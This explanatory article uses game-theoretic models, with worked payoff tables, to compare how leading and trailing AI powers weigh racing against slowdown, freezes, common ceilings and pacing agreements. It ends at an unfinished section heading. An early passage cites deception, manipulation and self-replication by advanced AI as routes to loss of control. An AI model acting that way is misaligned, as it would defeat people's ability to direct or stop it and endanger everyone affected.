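# Asymmetric payoffs between leading and trailing AI powers

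## What does it mean to lead or trail in AI, and why might it change what a state wants?

Leading and trailing AI powers have asymmetric payoffs when they stand to gain or lose different things from the same decision about artificial intelligence, usually whether to slow down. A leader is a state that is ahead in some AI capability or input, and a laggard, or trailing power, is one that is behind. The two may fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about an agreement to avoid it, because the agreement also affects which of them ends up richer and stronger. The usual pair is the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and its allies were uniquely placed to build the most advanced systems, and that China might also be able to compete.

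Leading in AI mostly means leading in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data, using computing power ("compute") that comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. This training is expensive, which keeps the number of contenders small. The capability gap between leader and laggard can be measured in test scores, compute or months, and a state can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

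The shared danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, manipulation and self-replication among the abilities that could cause it, and treats the damage as harming both the developer and its rival. A state therefore has to fear its rival's mistakes as well as the success it would fear in an ordinary arms race.

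Restraint is any deliberate limit on the pace or level of AI development, from a full pause to a slower schedule. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting more risk to do so. Most people in the 2026 debate used the word "pacing", which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one ever become necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) took his appeal as the starting point for a formal model.

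The American and Chinese governments have opened a dialogue on model testing and alerts about serious incidents, but ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes no commitment to slow development.

### A race between equals

The standard explanation for this reluctance is that nobody wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) frames it in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three ideas from that field make up most of the explanation.

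A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting safety, wealth, power and rank together. A best response is the choice that gives a state its highest payoff, given the other side's choice. A Nash equilibrium, or stable outcome, is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, even though one friend always misses out on their preferred shop. There can therefore be more than one stable outcome, and a stable outcome need not be good.

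In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is one that both players dislike. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed.

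RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have since applied the game to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI first.

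The first mover receives a payoff *A*. The second mover receives *B*, which is smaller than *A* in the case of interest but still positive, since a country can adopt a technology it did not invent. The difference, *A* − *B*, is the winner's advantage. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

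Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as letters. Suppose that being first is worth 12 and being second 2, that the cautious country's chance against a racing rival is 20%, and that the shared cost is 2. (A cost of 2 could mean a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that each side counts as a loss of 20.) If both countries hold to the baseline pace, each expects half of 12 plus half of 2, which is 7. A country that races alone expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 8, and its cautious rival 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 − 2 = 2. If both race, they are back to even chances but pay the cost, so each gets 5. With "slows down" standing for the baseline pace and Country 1's payoff first, the table is:

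| | Country 2 slows down | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 slows down** | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| **Country 1 races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

Racing is the best response to a cautious rival (a payoff of 8 rather than 7) and to a racing one (5 rather than 2). Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 7 if both were cautious.

This does not hold for every set of numbers. The main result of Abraham and colleagues is that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when

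(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival. In the example, racing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a prize worth 10 more than second place, so the gain is 3, which exceeds the cost of 2. If the cost rises to 4, racing alone gives a country 6, less than the 7 from joint restraint, so joint restraint becomes stable. Joint racing is stable too, because a country that slows down while its rival races gets 0 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither country gains by breaking joint restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

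Katzke and Futerman think the real race is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a joint race only 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it deceives gets 0. They argue that the case for racing assumes a technology powerful enough to overwhelm a rival's military, and that losing control of such a technology, or provoking a war over it, would be ruinous. Abraham and colleagues do not say which game the world is in. So the disagreement is mostly about the size of *c* relative to the prize.

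Repetition can also help sustain restraint. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries collect smaller returns each round until AGI arrives, and in any round there is a probability *p* that it does not. If each country fixes its pace at the start, joint restraint is stable when the steady pace yields more per round than racing alone does, by a margin that depends on *p*. With the numbers above, the required margin is only about 0.11 per round when *p* is 0.9, but 1 when *p* is 0.5. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while both sides think AGI is far away, which is awkward because alarm about the danger tends to rise as AGI gets closer.

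The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs, the same odds and the same view of the risk, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. It therefore cannot represent a lead, because equal effort always gives each country an even chance of winning. The same assumptions make "both slow down" worth the same to each side.

### The same race with one side ahead

Now give one country a head start and leave the prizes and the shared cost as they were. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of being first whenever both sides move at the same pace. In the first table, racing alone turned even odds into four to one, so let racing alone multiply either side's odds by four here too. A laggard that races while the leader slows then climbs from a 20% chance to 50%. A leader that races while the laggard slows goes from 80% to about 94%. With the leader's payoff first:

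| | Laggard slows down | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows down** | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **Leader races** | 9.4, 0.6 | 8, 2 |

When the two countries were equal, each ranked "both slow down" second, behind racing alone. The leader now ranks it first, because it is worth 10, compared with 9.4 for racing alone, 8 for a joint race and 5 for slowing down alone. The laggard still ranks it second, because racing alone is worth 5 and both slowing down only 4. The prize and the danger are the same for both, but racing alone adds 30 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning, worth 3, and only 14 to the leader's, worth 1.4. Each loses 2 to the added danger, so only the laggard gains by racing alone.

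So a leader can sincerely want mutual restraint without being any more responsible than its rival, and it may still race. The laggard does best by racing whatever the leader does, and when the laggard races, the leader gets 8 from racing and 5 from restraint. The only stable outcome is again a joint race, which gives the leader 8 and the laggard 2. Both would prefer an agreement on joint restraint, which would give them 10 and 4, but in this version only the laggard is tempted to break it.

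The numbers are invented, and some of the result depends on them. If the shared cost rises above 3, the laggard would also keep to a joint slowdown. If it falls below about 1.4, the leader is tempted to cheat as well. The result also depends on the size of the gap. A laggard with only a 5% chance would reach about 17% by racing alone, but that gain is worth 1.2, less than the shared cost of 2, so it would do better to slow down alongside the leader. In this set-up, the reluctant party is a laggard close enough to catch up. The leader values joint restraint more than the laggard does, and this result depends less on the numbers. It also appears in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a mutual pause is worth more to the "frontrunner" whenever winning carries any advantage.

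### Locking in the lead or giving it away

The second table assumes that the leader keeps its 80% chance when both sides slow down. That describes a freeze, in which restraint holds each side at its present level and so preserves the gap. Many people in trailing states expect restraint to lock in the lead in this way. In September 2026, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that Chinese experts thought both American camps in the argument over slowing down wanted to contain China's AI development and preserve US technological dominance.

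American politicians tend to have the opposite worry. Qi also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who said that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. When President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Some of this is fear of slowing down alone, which leaves the leader much worse off in the table above. A stronger claim is that even a slowdown both sides honoured would let the laggard catch up. That would be true of a common ceiling, a single limit for everyone, because the laggard could keep advancing towards it while the leader waited.

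The two intuitions may both be right, but only about different agreements. Suppose joint restraint means a common ceiling, and the laggard catches up before the race resumes. Each side then has an equal chance of winning, and joint restraint is worth 7 to each. For the laggard, this is the best outcome in the table, ahead of racing alone (5). For the leader, it is worse than racing alone (9.4) and worse even than a joint race (8), despite the danger of that race.

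## Why do a leader and a laggard choose differently when they face the same danger?

A state that is ahead can give up some speed for safety and still expect to win, while a state that is behind has no speed to spare. Skipping precautions is one of the few ways it can catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this difference in a short formal model, and several later models build on it. In all of them, a state gives up less by being cautious when it has a lead, but they differ on how a laggard behaves when it is far behind and on whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone once a race has started.

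### How much safety a lead can buy

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and some maximum. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

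A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two states know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). To overtake, the laggard has to be less careful than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, a laggard that only just overtakes has a safety level of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, which is at least as good as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

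With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, giving a 75% chance of disaster. (A lead of 0.2 equals the speed a state would gain by giving up 20 percentage points of safety.) At a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at 0.8 it falls to zero. The laggard never wins in this version of the model, but it still makes the race dangerous, because the leader has to move fast enough that the laggard does not find overtaking worth the risk.

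Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that everyone valued fully, an enmity of 0.8 would have the same effect as one of 0.4, and the leader in the example would double its safety level to 0.5.

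### What changes when both sides know the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both teams know the gap between them, any close race becomes dangerous, even one between two strong teams.

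This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a better performance raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is extremely high, the better performer is certain to win and the model gives the earlier result: the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, and the laggard's is that level multiplied by 1 − *e*. In the example with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05.

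When luck matters more, cutting corners gives less advantage, and both states become more careful. If they then learn how large the gap between them is, they compete less when it is large and cut corners much more when it is small. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, openness about the gap made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had raced as if it were behind while it was ahead, which suggests that a state's belief about its position can matter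 more than the position itself. The case is weaker as evidence for the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate it and because the speed of the build-up doesn't show that it was careless.

### When a laggard gambles and when it gives up

A laggard can also wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when it would prefer to. In the model, two states choose repeatedly and learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can hold back or try to use the technology to gain a decisive advantage. A disaster becomes more likely the closer the state goes to the limit of its knowledge.

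Being behind makes the same capability more dangerous to use. In one numerical example, a laggard that deploys its best technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it had caught up first, it could have deployed something equally powerful with a 1% chance. The laggard takes the higher risk only if its enmity towards the leader and the chance that its inferior technology will succeed are both high. Otherwise, it waits.

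Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind and has a chance of winning only by doing so. A leader may then take more risk too, because winning quickly would prevent a reckless laggard from causing a disaster that hits both.

In this model, greater danger deters the laggard only past a certain point. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can whenever each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back until it catches up, and above 20% the leader can wait as well. A safety advance that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous, by leading the laggard to deploy instead of waiting.

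### When the only choice is to pause or race

In all these models, states choose how careful to be. A moratorium is closer to a yes-or-no decision, and Roussel and colleagues model it that way. Their model concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. Each of two states either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins.

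Four other quantities describe the situation:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap, combining compute, research progress and wealth | 0.2 |
| *W* | The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 1 |
| *C* | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | varies |
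| σ (sigma) | Technological uncertainty | 0.2 |

*W* plays the same role as enmity in the earlier models, and *C* is the main addition. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *C* to zero, so that a disaster is never worse than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues let it rise above 1 to allow for catastrophes that would outweigh any victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

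*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp((1 − *s*)/σ). Each state's expected payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own)) × *C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s*(rival) × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival)) × *C*].

The first bracket is the value of winning, given the state's own safety level, and the second is the value of losing to a rival, given the rival's safety level. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe.

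The numbers that follow are a calculation from these formulas, using the values in the table. The leader wins 73% of the time if both pause, and also if both race. If the leader races alone, its chance rises to 85%. If the laggard races alone, its chance rises from 27% to 44%. With *C* set to 1, so that a catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

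| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| **Leader races** | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, so the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard races.

When the rival pauses, racing accounts for a larger share of the laggard's wins than of the leader's. Of every 85 wins the leader gets by racing while its rival pauses, it would have gotten 73 without racing, so only about 14% of its wins depend on racing. For the laggard, the share is about 39%. Racing also gives each of them a 15% chance of turning a victory into a catastrophe, which means losing the prize (1) and suffering a further loss of *C*. Racing is worthwhile if the share of wins it adds, multiplied by *W*, exceeds 0.15 × (1 + *C*). The leader's 0.14 is too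 small even when *C* is zero, while the laggard's 0.39 is large enough until *C* reaches about 1.57.

Pausing while the rival races reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, and the reduction is much larger when the leader pauses. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If only the leader pauses, the risk falls to under 7%, because the leader will probably still win and will do so safely. If only the laggard pauses, the risk falls just to about 13%, and the laggard gives up nearly half its chance of winning.

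Roussel and colleagues derive a threshold for each of these cases, which is the value of *C* above which a state pauses. Write *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, and *q* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Then the two thresholds are

- beside a pausing rival: *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1
- beside a racing rival: *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

The formulas are the same for both states, apart from *q*, which is 0.27 for the leader and 0.73 for the laggard. In the example they give:

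| | Pauses beside a pausing rival if *C* is above | Pauses beside a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| **Laggard** | 1.57 | 3.63 |

What happens therefore depends on how bad the two states think a catastrophe would be:

- **Below 0.70, both race.** Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. The leader would keep to a joint pause, but the laggard would not, and the leader will not pause alone.
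- **From 0.70 to 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races.** This is Subversion.
- **Above 1.57, both pause.** This is Safe Harmony. Up to 3.63 the laggard would still race against a racing leader, but the leader has no reason to race.

The fourth world, Trust, does not occur in this example. It is a coordination game in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. If the two states were level and everything else stayed the same, Trust would cover values of *C* from about 0.76 to 2.16. Under the formulas, a range of Subversion replaces the range of Trust once the gap exceeds roughly 0.12. Close rivals therefore mainly need assurance about each other. Across a wider gap, assurance is not enough, because in the Subversion range the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

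### Why the pause in this model suits the leader

A joint pause freezes the odds at 73 to 27. One of the two states still wins, but more slowly and without the danger. This is the leader's best outcome at any value of *C*. The model doesn't include a pause that lets the laggard catch up.

Both the laggard and the leader do better under a joint pause than a joint race. At *C* = 1, the laggard's payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.27 and the leader's from 0.47 to 0.73. But the laggard does slightly better still if it races after the leader has paused. Moving from there to a joint pause would lower the laggard's payoff by about 0.04 and raise the leader's by about 0.23, so the leader could compensate the laggard for agreeing and still gain, if it had a credible way of sharing the prize.

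Lowering the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 would also help, because the laggard would then join a pause once *C* exceeds 0.80 instead of 1.57. Reducing the uncertainty σ to 0.1 has the opposite effect. It raises the laggard's threshold to about 3.56, and Subversion covers values of *C* from 1.35 up to that threshold. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always succeeds in their formula, so σ works more like luck. Under that interpretation, the result matches what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about decisiveness.

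None of these thresholds is very high for a government that takes extinction seriously. If the laggard would much rather lose to its rival than see everyone die, its *C* is probably well above 1.57, and in this model it should pause when the leader does. A laggard that refuses must value a catastrophe differently, doubt that the risk is anywhere near 15%, or face a situation that the model leaves out.

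### How much depends on the assumptions

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But those answers concern advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the extra risk that a state creates by racing, and the model treats pausing as free of risk. The figure also affects how much speed a state gains, because accepting more risk brings more speed. If racing carries a 5% risk, Subversion covers a wider range, from 0.45 to 2.23. If it carries a 30% risk, Subversion disappears at this gap and a narrow range of Trust replaces it. The result therefore holds for modest risks, but not for every risk that experts discuss.

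The rule that only the winner can cause a catastrophe matters most for a laggard that is far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard's threshold rises as the gap widens, towards about 2.5 when the leader pauses. Such a laggard almost never wins, so it almost never causes a disaster, and racing accounts for a large share of its few wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a failed attempt can also be disastrous, and a laggard with little chance of success gives up. The second model seems more realistic, since a developer can lose control of a system without being first. Even in the first, a laggard that is far behind gains so little by racing that a small drawback would deter it.

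Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe does not bring restraint. In Tan's model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hits both sides whoever causes it. Waiting offers no protection, so the harm from a disaster counts equally against waiting and deploying and does not affect the choice between them. Tan contrasts this with the symmetric RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins.

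The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about how much a state reduces the shared risk by holding back. In the worked example, the leader cuts it by more than half and the laggard by about a seventh, while in Tan's model holding back doesn't reduce it at all. Tan's model therefore roughly fits a laggard that expects the leader to race and win, but not a leader with a comfortable margin.

All these models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, although a country can contain several rival developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026)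 that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well try to win. This weakens the case for expecting caution from a leading country. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team can be more cautious when it is further ahead of the second team. If both teams are in the same country, that country's lead over a foreign rival does much less to make them cautious.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In the experiment, 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company. Every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the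 game. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

That fits the models, but the finding is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance. In their fullest statistical models, being further ahead reduced Unsafe choices after a round in which both players chose Safe, but the effect was significant in only one of two versions (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). A rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was a better predictor of a player's choice. The planned test found no significant difference in behaviour when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, which is a problem for any theory in which greater danger produces restraint. Each player also bore only their own risk, so one player's carelessness could not ruin the other.

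Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments consider a catastrophe equally bad. If they disagreed, each state would be at a different point relative to its own thresholds. The model also lets each state choose only once, which is least plausible for Subversion. At *C* = 1, the leader pauses while it is 0.2 ahead, but if the racing laggard then cuts the lead to less than about 0.15, the leader's best response is to race too. A government that foresaw this might never pause, or might first build a longer lead. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing equilibrium in a game that continues over time, in which the follower always races and the leader pauses only until safety catches up or its rival does.

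## Does a slowdown freeze the gap, close it or widen it?

A slowdown can freeze, close or widen the gap, depending on what the agreement limits. Suppose the leader has 10 units of capability, the laggard has 8, and each adds 2 units a year. The gap is 2 units, or one year, because the laggard needs a year to reach the leader's current level. The table shows their levels at the end of each year, with the leader first.

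| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No restraint** | 12, 10 | 14, 12 | 16, 14 |
| **Freeze** | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| **Common ceiling at 10** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Common ceiling at 14** | 12, 10 | 14, 12 | 14, 14 |
| **Both at half speed** | 11, 9 | 12, 10 | 13, 11 |
| **Leader alone at half speed** | 11, 10 | 12, 12 | 13, 14 |

Under a freeze, the laggard stays 2 units behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A common ceiling at 10 stops only the leader at first, and the laggard catches up within a year. A ceiling at 14 changes nothing for two years, and the gap closes in the third. The leader may find this higher ceiling easier to accept because it has no immediate effect, but it may also leave the agreement just before the limit begins to constrain it.

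Halving both speeds leaves the gap unchanged in units, but the laggard now needs two years to reach the leader's present level instead of one. If some important military capability arrives at 12 units, the leader has it to itself for twice as long. The leader loses its whole lead in two years if it alone halves its speed, and in one year if it alone pauses.

The value of a freeze to the laggard also depends on what would happen without an agreement. In the table, racing leaves the gap at 2 units. If each side's capability instead grew by a fifth every year, the gap would widen to about 5 units in five years, and an early freeze would keep the laggard from falling further behind. Such compounding is most plausible if AI systems can improve themselves. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that even self-improvement would make a lead last, because they expect diminishing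 returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. A laggard that agrees with them has less reason to accept a freeze.

### A limit that rises with safety

Pacing, as the term is used in the 2026 debate, amounts to a common ceiling that moves. Fudenberg and Koh model it with two profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Unlike the players in most of the earlier models, each firm can change its speed at any time after seeing what the other has done.

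A firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) can grow with the firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the threshold still has to catch up with existing capability.

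Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than keeping pace with the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both keep pace. If the rival will race anyway, a firm that slows down loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, because the rival's capability grows just as fast either way.

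Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. There are three regions:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable.** Either firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a joint race by racing, and that is worth more than pacing.
- **Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both stable.** Both firms prefer pacing, but neither will slow down for long beside a rival that never does.
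- **Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.** A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races and the leader waits for it. The leader pauses if it is above the safety threshold and advances at the same rate as the threshold if it is level with it. Once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up with them, both advance at the rate the threshold rises. If the threshold starts at 10 and rises by 1 unit a year, the leader and laggard in the first table would meet at 12 after two years and then each advance by 1 unit a year.

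Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard starts at 0.10. If the leader slows down until the laggard catches up, but the laggard never slows, the leader gains a short period of safety and loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

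The rest of the following table is a calculation from the same formulas. Each payoff is per unit of that firm's own initial profit.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race from the start** | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| **Leader slows until the laggard catches up, then both race** | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| **Leader slows until the laggard catches up, then both pace** | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| **Both pace from the start and keep the gap** | 0.400 | 0.400 |

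Compared with a joint race, pacing that lets the laggard catch up raises the laggard's payoff by 36% and the leader's by 7%, while pacing that preserves the gap would raise both by 16%. The leader likes preserving the gap best, but the laggard would rather have the leader slow down briefly and then resume the race (a payoff of 0.428) than accept second place permanently (0.400). Two firms that both prefer restraint to racing can therefore still disagree strongly about which kind of restraint to adopt.

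The laggard also has a good argument that holding it back does not improve safety. Only the more capable firm determines the hazard, so the laggard adds no danger while it catches up. The argument is weaker if a developer behind the frontier can also cause a disaster, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium still exists for some levels of danger, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. If safety starts too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still risking disaster.

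Secrecy makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, firms see each other's progress only when a system is deployed, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing then survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator track their internal progress.

A gap gives the leader some protection against cheating. In the first table, with both sides at half speed, a laggard that secretly raced would gain 1 unit a year and take two years to catch up. Two states that are level under a common ceiling lack this protection, since even three months of undetected racing would put one of them half a unit ahead. An agreement that closes the gap therefore needs faster detection than one that preserves it.

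### Relative gains

The firms in this model care about a rival's progress only because it lowers their own profits. Many international relations theorists think that states care about the gap more directly. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that other theorists had underestimated how much the absence of a world government discourages cooperation. Without one, a state has to worry about relative gains, meaning what it gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. The political scientist Lieshout quotes a passage in which Grieco holds that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that benefits its partners more, even if it brings the state large absolute gains.

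A common ceiling at 10 fits this description from the leader's side, since both states become safer but the laggard also gains 2 units on the leader. Whether a freeze fits depends on the baseline. Neither side gains on the other relative to today's positions, but a laggard that expected to catch up by racing will measure from the position it expected to reach, and by that standard it loses 2 units. The two governments can therefore both object to unequal gains while using different baselines.

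If states cared only about the difference between them, they would have no reason to avoid a shared catastrophe. In the race between equals, each country got 7 from joint restraint and 5 from a joint race. The difference was zero either way, so a state that valued only the difference would be indifferent between the two outcomes. Hardly any government cares only about the gap, so the useful question is how much weight a government gives it.

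Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the weight states put on relative gains matters most when there are two states in a prisoner's dilemma. It matters much less if their absolute payoffs form some other game, and less still with more than two competitors. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, for example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state that subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own still prefers joint restraint to racing alone until that fraction exceeds 0.8. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it ignored its rival's payoff.

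The United States and China are close to the two-state case, in which Grieco's objection is strongest. Whether they also face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad a catastrophe would be.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, whereas earlier work had attributed this concern to their preferences. Even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to watch the gap if a stronger rival could use it to take something away, but it can largely ignore the gap otherwise. This explanation seems more useful for AI because it depends on what a lead would let a state do rather than on national character.

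In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could also use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A state without AGI that could still destroy some of an attacker's cities would therefore remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its most vital interests.

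If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard such as China can tolerate a larger gap than the race models imply, because losing would not mean total defeat. But it could still lose markets, influence over international rules, and disputes that don't involve its vital interests. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A laggard that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may act as if losing the race would mean total defeat.

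### Promises about later

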